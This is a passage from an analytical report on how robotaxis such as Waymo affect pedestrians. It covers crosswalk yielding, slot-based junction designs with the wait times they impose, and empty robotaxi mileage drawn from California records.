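Philip Koopman also disagreed with Waymo about the adjacent cars. He argued that Waymos should stop conspicuously for anyone standing in a marked crosswalk, because that might encourage other drivers to stop. Waymo did not admit a violation but acknowledged an "opportunity for continued improvement" in how its cars deal with pedestrians.

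### What California law requires

California law is slightly weaker than Fowler's statement that cars must always stop for pedestrians in a crosswalk. Section 21950 of the state's Vehicle Code requires drivers to yield to pedestrians crossing in a marked crosswalk, or in an unmarked one at an intersection, and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary for their safety. Pedestrians may not suddenly leave the kerb when a car is close enough to be an immediate hazard, or needlessly delay traffic in a crosswalk.

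A driver can therefore sometimes satisfy the law by slowing down and letting the pedestrian pass ahead. Someone standing on the kerb is not yet crossing, so a car that drives on because it predicts they will stay there probably complies. But the law makes no exception for a driver who expects a person already in the crosswalk to give way. Fowler had his feet on the stripes, and sometimes he was halfway across. On the natural reading of the law, the cars should have yielded to him.

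As Fowler noted, police at the time had no way to ticket a driverless car. California has since adopted rules that let officers cite the company operating the car.

### What is known about yielding now

No published test appears to have repeated Fowler's count since Waymo changed how its cars drive. The largest later collection of evidence is a CNN investigation from June 2026, summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026). CNN drew on government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints to cities and videos, and found hundreds of incidents in which Waymos allegedly made serious mistakes, including failing to yield to pedestrians. Many of the complaints came from San Francisco, where residents described close calls with schoolchildren, crossing guards and wheelchair users.

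CNN also reviewed about 1,200 crashes that Waymo had reported from January 2025 to April 2026. According to HeadTopics' *Waymo*, a summary in Spanish, the company's cars were not at fault in most of them, and none of the crashes they seemed responsible for caused an injury classed as serious.

Waymo answered, correctly, that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides, but that fraction doesn't show how often its cars yield to pedestrians. If each of the 500,000 weekly rides passed two people waiting at crosswalks, the fleet would have a million such encounters a week. A few hundred recorded incidents would be very few against that total, but people rarely file a complaint because a car failed to let them cross, so the records would look much the same whether Waymos yielded to 90% of pedestrians or 40%.

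Other records have the same gap. Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) relays data that Fast Company obtained from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center, but it focuses on how much of the city's time and money robotaxis consume. flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem*, a critical blog post, cites a 2024 NBC survey in which about seven of 30 San Francisco crossing guards reported close calls with Waymos while guiding children across. The sample is small, and the survey predates the change in driving style. Still, a guard leading children over a crosswalk clearly intends to cross.

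*Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that in close encounters, pedestrians gave way more often to AVs than to cars with human drivers. When the AV started out faster than 3.5 metres per second (about 8 mph) and the pedestrian was walking rather than running, the pedestrian yielded 74% of the time. The paper suggests that people yielded because they were unfamiliar with the cars or unsure how the cars would respond. Yielding more to AVs is the opposite of what Adam Millard-Ball's crossing game predicts, at least for people who have not yet learned to trust the cars.

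How a car approaches may matter as much as who is driving it. *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians in computer-generated encounters yielded more than 60% of the time when a car was within 5 metres and had started out faster than 2.5 metres per second. They also yielded more often when a nearby car was still accelerating. Real pedestrians may behave differently, but if they react this way, a car can get them to yield by not slowing down.

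### The case for assertive cars

Other people on the road need to predict what a car will do. Margines argues that an assertive driver blends in and does what others expect. At a four-way stop, a car that waits when its turn comes forces everyone else to work out who should go next, and two drivers may decide to go at the same moment. A car that takes its turn promptly avoids this. The same is true of merging and turning left across oncoming traffic.

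Hesitant cars may also get hit from behind, and front-to-rear crashes are the weakest part of Waymo's safety record. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) counted 186 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County from the start of 2026 to early October. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of them, in many cases presumably at a red light, where a different driving style would not have helped. But Understanding AI found that when a Waymo's own driving may have contributed to a serious crash, the problem was usually too much caution.

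A timid car also delays everyone behind it. If a robotaxi with one passenger waits two minutes behind a delivery truck, and a bus carrying 40 people is stuck behind the robotaxi, the people on the bus lose a combined 80 minutes. One Slashdot reader described a Waymo at a three-way stop that could not move for at least five minutes because a crowd was walking to a parking garage, with five or six cars trapped there. Other readers replied that there were far more people in the crowd than in the cars, and that such a place needs a traffic light.

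The injury record has not got worse either. Waymo reported a total of 100 million driverless miles in late 2025, so most of the 271 million miles in its latest comparison date from after its cars began driving more assertively. The company's estimate for crashes that injure pedestrians hardly changed between the end of 2025 and June 2026. The estimate combines five metropolitan areas, so it could miss a small change in San Francisco, but it rules out a large increase in injuries across the fleet.

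The cars are also good at detecting people. Jeffrey Tumlin ran San Francisco's transport agency until the end of 2024 and often clashed with the robotaxi companies. He told the journalist David Zipper that, as a regular passenger, he had watched Waymos become better than he was at spotting hidden pedestrians and predicting what they would do. If he is right, a Waymo that drives past someone at a crosswalk has usually detected them and predicted that they will wait.

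The case for assertive driving is strong, but most of it concerns how a Waymo treats other vehicles and obstacles. A car can take its turn at a four-way stop and drive around a delivery truck while still yielding to everyone in a crosswalk. Yielding less to pedestrians also wouldn't prevent many rear-end crashes, since few of the serious ones that Understanding AI reviewed happened while the Waymo was yielding. The crowd at the parking garage is the only example here where the car couldn't move unless pedestrians gave way.

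### One update changes every car

A robotaxi that yields to fewer pedestrians can complete more rides. Suppose that 1,200 cars, roughly Waymo's fleet around San Francisco, each complete a ride every 30 minutes, including the drive to the next passenger, for a total of 2,400 rides an hour. If each car yields to seven or eight fewer pedestrians per ride, at 8 seconds each, it saves about a minute. The fleet can then complete 2,483 rides an hour, an increase that would otherwise take about 40 extra cars. These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo has not said that it reasons this way. But the company and its passengers benefit from the time saved, while pedestrians wait longer to cross.

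Pedestrians' waits grow quickly as cars yield less often. On a street where a car arrives every 6 seconds, no gap is long enough to cross in, and each car yields independently with the same probability p, an average of (1 − p)/p cars go by before one stops.

| Share of cars that yield | Cars that pass first, on average | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.25 | 1.5 seconds |
| 50% | 1 | 6 seconds |
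| 30% | 2.3 | 14 seconds |
| 10% | 9 | 54 seconds |

When the share falls from 50% to 30%, the pedestrian waits 8 seconds longer. A further fall from 30% to 10% adds 40 seconds.

The calculation suits human drivers because they differ from one another. If one driver ignores a pedestrian, another may stop a few seconds later. Cars with the same software are more likely to repeat one another's decisions. Suppose the software always recognises that half of the people at a crosswalk want to cross, but never recognises this in the other half, perhaps because they stand still or use a wheelchair. The fleet's yielding rate is 50%, as in the second row of the table, but half of the people cross at once and the other half wait until a human driver stops or the traffic thins out. Fowler's results were less extreme, since cars sometimes did stop for the same man at the same crosswalk.

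Human drivers also change their habits one at a time. To get them to yield more often, a city has to persuade or fine hundreds of thousands of people, which takes years and gives pedestrians time to adjust. A software update can change every Waymo in the city within days. Pedestrians have no way of knowing about the update, so they keep relying on what they learned from the old version. Schreiber said the accelerating Waymo caught him off guard, and that he then guessed, correctly, that the company had made its programming more aggressive.

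Updates can help pedestrians just as quickly. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Riggs says that because the company can patch the whole fleet, it should not repeat the same error. But the article also reports that Austin's school district had documented 19 cases of Waymos illegally passing school buses in the first months of one school year, though Riggs thought some were less alike than they seemed. A company could still get its cars to yield to everyone with a foot in a crosswalk much sooner than any campaign could get human drivers to do so.

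Predictions about pedestrians can be self-fulfilling. If cars go first whenever they predict that a person will wait, more people will learn to wait. If engineers then train the next version on recent trips, the data will include more examples of people waiting, so the new version will predict waiting and go first more often. Each version's predictions would be accurate when compared with what people did. Nobody has shown that this is happening in San Francisco, but testing one car at a time could not reveal it.

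### The Santa Monica collision

In January 2026, soon after the reports of more assertive driving, a Waymo collided with a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica. No investigator has linked the collision to more assertive driving. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, the empty car had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph zone. The child got out of the last of five cars queuing in the opposite direction and crossed quickly between two of them. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

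NHTSA is examining how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, as well as whether they keep to the speed limit, according to SlashGear's *'Horrifying Wake Up Call': CA Teamsters Demand Waymo's License Be Revoked*. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. Safety experts told Axios that context and judgement matter in avoiding a crash, as well as quick reactions (*Robot vs. human*, 2026).

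Small differences in speed mattered a great deal here because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. The braking that, by Waymo's account, slowed its car from 17 mph to under 6 would have stopped it completely from about 16 mph. The child, still running, might have hit the side of the car anyway. But a car that had slowed to 12 or 13 mph because it was passing a school at drop-off time would probably have stopped short of her. The Waymo could have been going too fast for that street at that hour even if a human driver would have hit her harder.

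### Measuring whether people can cross

The statistics count collisions like this one but not pedestrians who give up and walk home. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) notes that the insurers' study also leaves out Waymos blocking bike lanes and passing school buses.

The number of pedestrians that cars hit at a crossing is roughly the number who want to cross when a car is coming, times the share who go in front of it, times the chance that the car hits someone who does. If 10 million people want to cross, half of them go, and each has a 2 in a million chance of being hit, cars will hit ten people. If only a tenth of them go and cars are five times as likely to hit each one, cars will still hit ten people, but 4 million more people will have had to wait.

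Injury counts are also too small to reveal a moderate loss of access. If the cars' new style led a fifth fewer people to step out in front of them, the expected number of pedestrian injury crashes in Waymo's comparison would fall from 7 to 5.6. Chance alone can easily move such a count by two or three, so people would either miss the drop or mistake it for an improvement in safety.

Pedestrians' access needs its own measurements, starting with the share of cars that yield. Researchers have long collected yielding data for human drivers, and *Large Language Models for Pedestrian Safety* (2025) cites an open dataset from Minnesota. A city could compare robotaxis with human drivers by having trained staff step into a set of crosswalks in the same way each time and recording which cars yield. It would need about 160 passes by each kind of car to have a four-in-five chance of telling a yielding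 rate of 30% from one of 45%. The staff should sometimes stand still at the kerb, and some should use a wheelchair or walk slowly, because an average can hide a group for whom the cars never stop. Repeating the count after each major software update would show whether the fleet's behavior had changed.

A camera at the crosswalk could measure how long people wait at the kerb before stepping out. The longest tenth of waits matter more than the average, since a parent who regularly waits a minute and a half will start driving to the park instead. The camera could also count people who wait and then turn away. It would miss those who have already stopped coming, so a city would also have to ask residents which streets they avoid, preferably both before and after the fleet grows.

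Waymo probably already has much of this information. Its cars have to track nearby people to predict who will cross, so the company should be able to work out how often its cars yielded at a given crosswalk and how long people there had been waiting. Arizona lawmakers proposed that companies report near misses to regulators, but Maxwell notes that the bill failed. Even if it had passed, it would not have covered a person who stood at the kerb while ten cars went by, because none of them came close to hitting anyone.

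## Junctions without traffic lights and streams of cars without gaps

A pedestrian can face a long wait even if no car refuses to yield, because the gaps in the traffic may be too short to cross in. For two decades, engineers have been designing junctions that could produce such traffic. They propose to remove the traffic lights and give each self-driving car its own time slot to drive through. The cars would have to be connected, meaning they exchange radio messages with a computer at the junction. In the purest version, every vehicle on the road would have to be a connected self-driving car.

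### How a car reserves its path

The best-known design comes from two computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin. Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, compare it to booking a hotel room. A computer at the junction divides the area where the roads cross into a grid of tiles and handles each approaching car as follows:

1. The car sends a request that gives its expected arrival time and speed, its size, the direction it wants to take, and how hard it can accelerate and brake.
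2. The computer simulates the car's path across the grid and works out which tiles the car would cover at each moment, with a small safety margin.
3. If another car has already reserved one of those tiles for the same moment, the computer rejects the request. Otherwise it reserves the tiles and sends a confirmation, which also tells the car how to accelerate while crossing.
4. A car with a confirmation crosses as agreed. A car without one slows down and asks again, and it may not enter the junction until it has a reservation.

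Requests are handled in the order they arrive. Cars from all directions can be in the junction at once as long as no two need the same tile at the same moment, so few cars have to stop.

In an early version of the protocol, heavy traffic eventually came to a standstill even though every car followed the rules. Cars had to keep a constant speed inside the junction, so a car that had slowed down while waiting for a reservation crossed slowly and occupied its tiles for longer. This forced the next car to slow down even more. Dresner and Stone fixed the problem by letting cars speed up as they crossed.

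In simulation, the final version delayed the average car by about a third of a second in heavy traffic, with three lanes in each direction and a speed limit of 25 metres per second (56 mph). In a simpler test with one lane each way, the reservation system added less than a tenth of a second per car at a traffic level that overwhelmed ordinary lights. These results assume that all the cars are autonomous and that none of them skids, and they cover a single junction with 250 metres of road from end to end.

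Dresner and Stone wanted every approaching vehicle to get across eventually, but the AV-only version of their system makes no such provision for people on foot. It keeps the lights red all the time to show humans that it is "never safe to enter". Dresner and Stone knew this would not work in a real city, and they also designed a mixed version in which the lights turn green for human drivers in rotation, while AVs with reservations may pass through red. They suggested ordinary push-button signals for pedestrians and cyclists but did not simulate them.

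Dresner and Stone found that when 5% of the cars had human drivers and each lane got a green light in turn, the average delay for all cars fell sharply. But in light traffic the human drivers waited longer than they would have at an ordinary light. Dresner and Stone considered this acceptable because the other 95% gained so much. This suggests that pedestrians who press a button to cross, if they are also a minority, could wait longer too.

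Cars pass so close to one another in these junctions that each car's software ignores the other vehicles there, because it would otherwise treat every near miss as an imminent crash. Dresner and Stone simulated a sudden breakdown of one car with no warning to the rest. With six lanes in each direction, more than 70 cars crashed. Sending the other cars an emergency message and accepting no new reservations reduced the typical number to one or two.

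### Doubling the number of cars

Letting cars through a junction in the order of their requests is fair but wasteful in heavy traffic. *Optimization-Based Intersection Control for Connected Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* (Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues, 2024) cites research that found several situations in which ordinary traffic lights did better. *Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) shows what causes the waste and how to avoid it.

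The main model has two single-lane roads that cross, with cars arriving at random on both. Two cars from the same road can follow each other closely. If the second car comes from the other road, it needs a longer gap so that it can stop if the first one gets stuck. Each switch between the roads therefore adds a delay of about 1.47 seconds in the model. A traffic light loses 5 to 8 seconds at each change, but it changes much less often.

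Suppose a car can follow another from the same road after 1 second, and a car from the other road after 2.47 seconds. If equal numbers of cars arrive on the two roads in random order, the next car comes from the other road half the time, so the average is about 1.74 seconds per car, or 2,070 cars an hour. If the junction lets ten cars from one road go and then ten from the other, the average falls to 1.15 seconds, or about 3,140 cars an hour. As the groups get larger, the total approaches 3,600 cars an hour, the capacity of a single road with no junction.

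Tachet and colleagues found the same pattern. Their first-come, first-served rule, FAIR, could handle only slightly more traffic than a traffic light. A second rule, BATCH, groups cars from the same road when traffic builds up. As the permitted group size grows, BATCH's capacity approaches twice that of the light. Both rules also greatly reduce delay. MIT News' *When slower is faster* explains that the cars gain time by slowing down well before the junction, not by driving faster, so that they can arrive exactly when their slot begins and cross at a good speed.

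The doubling is a theoretical maximum for a junction where every car is connected, compared with a light on a fixed timer rather than one that responds to traffic. Tachet and colleagues also do not determine what happens when the extra cars reach the next junction.

Their main analysis includes two streams of cars competing for the same space but no pedestrians. Asian Scientist's *Slot Intersections Could Mean The Death Of Traffic Lights* says such junctions "can easily accommodate pedestrian and bicycle crossing". That may be true, but the time given to crossing would use up some of the gain in capacity. If all the cars had to pause for 15 seconds in every minute to let people cross, the junction would lose a quarter of its capacity, though it would still carry one and a half times as many cars as the junction with a traffic light in the comparison.

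### How long it takes for a gap to appear

If the lights disappear and nothing replaces them for pedestrians, people on foot have to wait for a gap between cars. The wait can be calculated for the simplest case, in which no car yields, the pedestrian needs a gap of τ seconds, and cars arrive at random at an average rate of λ per second. "At random" means that a car is equally likely to arrive in the next second no matter how long ago the last one passed.

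The chance that a gap lasts at least τ seconds is p = e^(−λτ). On average, (1 − p)/p gaps are too short before one is long enough. The same reasoning applies to cars that each yield with a certain probability.

It remains to find m, the average length of the gaps that are too short. All gaps together average 1/λ seconds. Those that are long enough average τ + 1/λ, because after τ seconds without a car, the next one is still 1/λ seconds away on average. The overall average must combine the two kinds in proportion:

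1/λ = p(τ + 1/λ) + (1 − p)m

The average wait is the number of short gaps times their average length, or (1 − p)m/p. Taking (1 − p)m from the equation above and dividing by p gives

average wait = (e^(λτ) − λτ − 1)/λ

German planners assume a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, so crossing a street 8.4 metres wide takes 7 seconds. Niels and colleagues use 0.8 metres per second to allow for slow walkers, which raises the crossing time to 10.5 seconds.

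| Cars per hour, both directions together | Share of gaps that last at least 7 seconds | Average wait for a person who needs 7 seconds | Average wait for a person who needs 10.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 31% | 6 seconds | 18 seconds |
| 1,200 | 10% | 21 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 1,800 | 3% | 57 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 2,400 | 0.9% | 151 seconds | 27 minutes |

The wait grows much faster than the traffic. If a new kind of junction let a road carry 2,400 cars an hour instead of 1,200, the average wait would be seven times as long for the faster walker and 19 times as long, or 27 minutes, for the slower one. The slower walker is unlikely to wait that long and would instead take a risk, make a detour or stay at home. Traffic growth from any other cause would have the same effect.

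The spacing of the cars matters as much as their number. At 1,800 cars an hour, one car passes every 2 seconds on average. If the cars arrive at random, the faster walker waits 57 seconds. If they are spaced exactly 2 seconds apart, she can never cross, because no gap is longer than 2 seconds. If the same cars travel in platoons of 20, one second apart, each platoon takes 19 seconds to pass and the next arrives 21 seconds after that. She waits about 8 seconds on average and never more than 26.

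Evenly spaced cars can make a fairly quiet street impossible to cross on foot. Above about 514 cars per hour, every gap is too short for a pedestrian who needs 7 seconds to cross. If the same number of cars arrived at random, that pedestrian would wait only 5 seconds on average.

Traffic lights create platoons as a side effect, because cars queue at red and leave together at green. The lights therefore help people cross at the junction and also further down the road, in the gaps between platoons. Tachet and colleagues describe the opposite pattern on the approach to their junction, where speed control spaces the cars evenly. They count this as an advantage, and it does benefit the cars.

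A batch rule could bring back the platoons on the far side of the junction. In the example with ten cars from each road in turn, each road would be clear for about 14 seconds between groups, long enough for either walker to cross. At a real junction, however, cars turning in from the other road might fill that gap. Two designs with the same capacity could therefore give pedestrians quite different chances to cross. Testing the cars one at a time would not reveal this, because every car in an evenly spaced stream could keep a safe distance and arrive exactly on time without ever encountering a pedestrian.

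### Designs that give pedestrians a turn

At an ordinary traffic light, pedestrians can usually cross one road while cars on the other have green. Niels and colleagues point out that a slot-based junction has no such phase. It gives the right of way to one vehicle at a time, on request, so pedestrians get a turn only if something requests it for them.

Their own design does this with sensors at the kerb. When a pedestrian arrives, the junction's computer adds a green phase for that crossing to its list of requests. Every 3 seconds, it recalculates the schedule for all known cars and pedestrians to minimise their total delay. Pedestrians don't need a phone or a transmitter. They see a normal signal, which turns green for 5.4 seconds so that they can start walking and then leaves enough time for slow walkers to finish.

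Niels and colleagues tested this in a simulation of a small four-way junction with a speed limit of 30 kilometres an hour. They capped each pedestrian's wait at 42 seconds, although the computer could exceed the cap if it found no other solution. Compared with a traffic light that adapts to demand, cars lost much less time and pedestrians waited about as long. *Simulation-Based Evaluation of a New Integrated Intersection Control Scheme* (Niels, Mitrovic and colleagues, 2020) describes the same group's earlier scheme, which served requests in order and coped less well with heavy traffic.

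The most useful result came from changing the weights, which determine how much each person's delay counts in the total. At first, a second of delay counted the same for a pedestrian as for a car. When Niels and colleagues multiplied the pedestrian's weight by five, pedestrians waited less and cars waited more, but both still waited less than at the traffic light at every traffic level tested. Longer green phases raised average waits slightly, because they were harder to fit into the schedule and the computer used them less often.

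The group then simulated a real junction in Munich during the morning peak, with trucks, buses and cyclists as well as cars and pedestrians. *Optimization-Based Autonomous Intersection Management* (Niels, Bogenberger and colleagues, 2024) reports that delays for cars, trucks and buses fell by more than 70% compared with the existing lights, while those for pedestrians and cyclists stayed about the same. No pedestrian could wait longer than 40 seconds. Each pedestrian's wait was shorter when there were more people on foot, because the computer adds up the weights it gives everyone at the kerb, whereas their number makes no difference when they have to wait for a gap in traffic.

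The 70% in this simulation applies to estimated numbers of pedestrians and cyclists, based partly on 15-minute counts. When Niels and colleagues tried lower and higher numbers, the waits changed, and they conclude that the green phases and weights need tuning for each situation. It is also uncertain whether people would obey the signals. If they often crossed on red, cars would have to slow down and request new slots, and some of the 70% would be lost.

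On wide roads, an island in the middle can shorten waits for both pedestrians and cars. In *Research on Two-Stage Pedestrian Crossing Inductive Signal Control Strategy for Autonomous Intersection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) simulated a junction where people cross six lanes in two stages, each with its own signal. Pedestrians waited 48% less on average than when they had to cross in one go, and cars waited 36% less. In one of the busiest cases, cars waited 6% longer with the island, but pedestrians still waited 41% less.

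Zhang and colleagues also compared their design with a junction that had no pedestrians. Pedestrians increased the average delay for cars by 293% with the island and by 697% without it. These percentages are large partly because cars wait so little when nobody crosses. For example, a 293% increase turns a delay of 1 second into one of about 4 seconds.

The formula for random traffic shows why an island shortens the wait so much. Suppose 2,400 cars an hour are split equally between two directions. A person who needs 7 seconds to cross the whole street needs only 3.5 seconds for each half, and has to watch for only 1,200 cars an hour on each. Her average wait is about 3 seconds at the kerb and another 3 on the island, instead of 151 seconds without it. The slower walker waits 18 seconds in total instead of 27 minutes. These figures include no extra safety margin for either half, but most of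 the reduction would remain even with a generous one.

In Zhang and colleagues' design, the system requests a green phase for pedestrians only when five people are waiting or the first has waited 30 seconds, so a person who arrives alone at a quiet hour waits half a minute before the request is even made. Physical barriers keep people off the road during the red phase. The paper also mentions a more extreme proposal by other researchers, in which pedestrians cross the junction in small automated shuttles. Zhang and colleagues object that this could mean long waits when many people want to cross, and that getting on and off would be unpleasant.

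None of these designs deals with someone who simply walks into the road. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025) say that, to their knowledge, their paper *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections* is the first to address this at a signal-free junction. In their simulation, a car that detects a pedestrian switches to an emergency mode and keeps out of an area around that person. The size of the area depends on the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, the distance between them and the pedestrian's direction. The other cars then receive new schedules to avoid hitting the car that has braked.

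This is essential for safety, but it treats the pedestrian as a rare disturbance. If people learned that stepping out always worked and that the signal was slow, they could come to rely on the emergency mode to cross. The junction would then have the problem that Adam Millard-Ball predicted for ordinary streets, and each interruption would affect many more cars.

Cities could also keep the lights and coordinate them with the cars. *An Advanced Traffic Control Model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2026) describes a system that plans signals and the movements of connected cars together, taking pedestrians into account. In simulations and in field tests at Mcity, a test site in Ann Arbor, Michigan, it reduced delay for vehicles and pedestrians by up to 35%, though the usual reduction was probably smaller. The approach has already worked with real vehicles,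 and pedestrians keep a familiar signal.

### Whether pedestrians have to lose

No public street appears to have a junction that runs entirely on reserved slots. *Teaching Cars to Drive* (Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos, 2025), an overview of the field, presents such junctions as a prospect for when all vehicles are connected and fully automated. Researchers test their methods in simulators, on closed tracks such as Mcity, and in miniature cities such as Cornell University's, which has 70 robotic cars at 1:25 scale. Today's robotaxis stop at ordinary traffic lights like other cars. A junction that excluded human drivers could not open any time soon, even in San Francisco, where robotaxis already operate.

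An urban planner writing in The Conversation nevertheless argued that efficient driverless cars and streets where people can comfortably walk and cycle are "mutually exclusive". Like Millard-Ball, the planner expected people to delay safe cars and thought cities might respond by restricting people.

The Munich simulation is evidence against the planner's argument, at least for a single junction. Delays to cars fell by more than two thirds, and pedestrians were no worse off. This was possible because traffic lights create a lot of time that neither drivers nor pedestrians can use, and better scheduling recovers some of it. The argument is stronger for the street between junctions, where people may cross wherever they like and no computer schedules their crossings.

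Long waits there are avoidable too, because the figures in the table are for a street with no crossing where no car yields. At 2,400 cars an hour, the pedestrian's average wait would fall from 151 seconds to about 13 if one car in ten stopped for her and held up the rest of the traffic while she crossed. A signal that limited waits to 40 seconds would rule out the worst cases, including the slower walker's 27 minutes. Designers can provide either of these, or an island, without giving up self-driving cars.

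Junctions may not give pedestrians time to cross unless somebody asks for it, because researchers and engineers mostly measure how well vehicles move. *Digital Twins for Intelligent Intersections* (2025), a review of research on computer models of junctions, found that studies almost always judge success by vehicle delay, queue length and the number of vehicles that get through. Most of the models leave pedestrians out or represent them only as rough average flows. By those measures, a green phase for pedestrians only lowers a junction's score, so a junction that nobody can cross on foot scores best.

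A city that commissioned such a junction could specify the longest acceptable wait for a pedestrian, the walking speed that the signals must allow for, and how much a pedestrian's time counts compared with a car's. In the Munich simulation, the two counted equally, and vehicles received nearly all of the benefit. In the earlier simulation, a pedestrian's time counted five times as much as a car's, and both cars and pedestrians benefited.

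## Empty robotaxis and extra trips

The more cars a street carries, the longer people wait to cross it, so self-driving cars affect pedestrians if they add traffic. A robotaxi adds traffic when it drives empty and when it carries someone who would otherwise have walked, taken the bus or stayed at home. California's records measure the empty driving fairly well, but the extra trips are much harder to count.

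### How many miles are empty

Luiza Hatlestad, of the campaign group San Diego 350, writes that nearly half of the 121 million miles Waymo drove in California over 18 months had no passenger. Her article gives no source, but the figure almost certainly comes from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which requires robotaxi companies to report their mileage every quarter. The companies black out much of the detail, but the public totals divide the miles into three stages: driving with no ride assigned, driving to pick somebody up, and driving with a passenger. The first two stages make up the empty miles.

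*Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) adds up these records from August 2023, when Waymo's commercial service in San Francisco began, to December 2025. They cover 13.8 million trips and 86.3 million miles, and a passenger was aboard for 53.6% of those miles. The Overhead Wire's *What CPUC Data Reveals About Waymo’s Deadheading and Utilization* gives shares for two months in that period, and Hubbard has the latest figures.

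| Period | Share of Waymo's California miles without a passenger |
|---|---|
| August 2023 | 64% |
| January 2024 | 51.5% |
| September 2025 | 44.3% |
| April to June 2026 | 41.1% |
| July to September 2026 | 47.9% |

Hatlestad's 18 months probably ran from January 2025 to June 2026, when the true share was closer to 44%. "Nearly half" wasn't accurate until the next quarter.

Most of the early improvement came from shorter drives to the pick-up. As the fleet and the number of customers grew, a free car was more often nearby, and Abdelhalim found that empty miles per trip fell from about 5.1 to 2.8. The share of miles driven with no ride assigned showed no trend. The journalist David Zipper told Streetsblog California (2026) that this was "the biggest problem".

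Empty driving then increased. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove about 5.1 million more miles in California than in the second, although it gave 3% fewer rides. About 4.4 million of the extra miles were empty, and the miles with no ride assigned rose by half. If the total distance to pick-ups stayed about the same, cars with no ride assigned drove 13 million miles that quarter, or about four fifths of all the empty miles. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand during a slow summer, that cars may have been preparing for new territory, or that Waymo may have spread them less efficiently while its freeway service was only partly restored. The public data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

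### Comparison with Uber and Lyft

Human-driven ride-hailing cars also drive many miles empty. Abdelhalim cites an estimate that over 40% of their miles are empty, and in Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Speaks* (2026), Waymo's manager for policy research gives roughly 40% for both ride-hailing and AV fleets. Waymo's share of empty miles was about the same in the spring of 2026 and clearly higher in the summer.

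Uber and Lyft cars in New York drive 0.49 empty miles for every mile with a passenger, while Waymo cars in California drive 0.71, according to a study by Hunter College and Open Plans, a group that campaigns for streets designed around people. Streetsblog NYC reported the findings in *Waymo Cars Mean Way Mo' Traffic* (2026). At these rates, a Waymo drives 1.71 miles in total to carry someone one mile, 14.8% more than the 1.49 miles an Uber or Lyft drives.

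Waymo reasonably objects that its own figure would be lower in a city as dense as New York, where the next passenger is usually closer. But its cars would also spend less time parked there, which would raise the figure. Waymos in California spend about 58% of their empty time in a parking space, and the study estimates that every 1% cut in parked time would add 1.5% to empty driving. Human drivers may also have an advantage because they start work from home, so they are already spread around the city.

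Waymo says it has every reason to reduce empty miles because it pays for them itself, whereas Uber and Lyft leave that cost to their drivers. At Waymo's request, researchers at two University of California campuses modelled a fleet and found that letting its cars wait at the kerb between rides cut empty miles by more than 60%. A Streetsblog NYC article (2026) that opposes an unregulated robotaxi fleet cites a similar finding, that keeping AVs away from the kerb raises daily vehicle miles by nearly 60%. The two sides seem to agree about the effect but disagree about whether robotaxis should get the kerb space. Waymo says it prefers off-street lots and parks no more than one waiting car on each side of a block.

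### Which trips robotaxis replace

The New York study estimates that 2,000 robotaxis would add 293,800 vehicle miles a day if no other taxi trips disappeared. If the robotaxis only took over trips from Uber and Lyft, the same ratios imply an increase of about 38,000 miles a day. The effect on traffic depends heavily on how passengers would otherwise have traveled, if at all.

The table shows how many vehicle miles a robotaxi adds for each mile it carries a passenger. It assumes that the trip is the same length either way, that a private car needs no detour to park, and that the bus runs with or without this passenger.

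| What the passenger would have done | Vehicle miles without the robotaxi | Added at 41.1% empty | Added at 47.9% empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walked, cycled, taken transit or stayed at home | 0 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Driven their own car | 1 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Taken a ride-hail car, New York rate | 1.49 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Taken a ride-hail car that is 40% empty | 1.67 | 0.03 | 0.25 |

Replacing a private car trip with a robotaxi trip still adds traffic, because the robotaxi also drives empty between passengers, while the private car would have driven only as far as its owner wanted to go. Some private car trips also involve extra driving, such as when a parent drives a teenager to football and comes home alone.

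No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to establish how Waymo's passengers would otherwise have travelled. Greifenstein and colleagues (2026), whom Abdelhalim cites, studied what leads people in San Francisco to use robotaxis, which is a different question. Asked about this for Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Is Not In The ‘Vision Zero’ Toolbox*, a Waymo policy manager said that the company wants to get people out of their own cars, but he offered no proof that it is doing so. According to the article, experts think robotaxis would more likely draw New Yorkers away from public transport. Hatlestad points out that the average Waymo trip, at 3.9 miles, is an easy distance by bus or bike. It is also an ordinary distance for a car, so it is little evidence of which one the robotaxi replaced.

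Zipper warns that if robotaxis lead to much more driving, total crashes could rise even though each mile is safer. This is unlikely when people take a robotaxi instead of driving their own cars. A Waymo has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile, so it would have to drive more than five times as far as the private car to cause as many, and it currently drives about twice as far. The warning applies more to passengers who would have taken the bus, since their trips put additional cars on the road.

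### Households with a chauffeur

Researchers have lent people chauffeurs to try to find out how they would travel if they owned a self-driving car. The chauffeur does what the car would do, including running errands alone and driving home to avoid parking fees.

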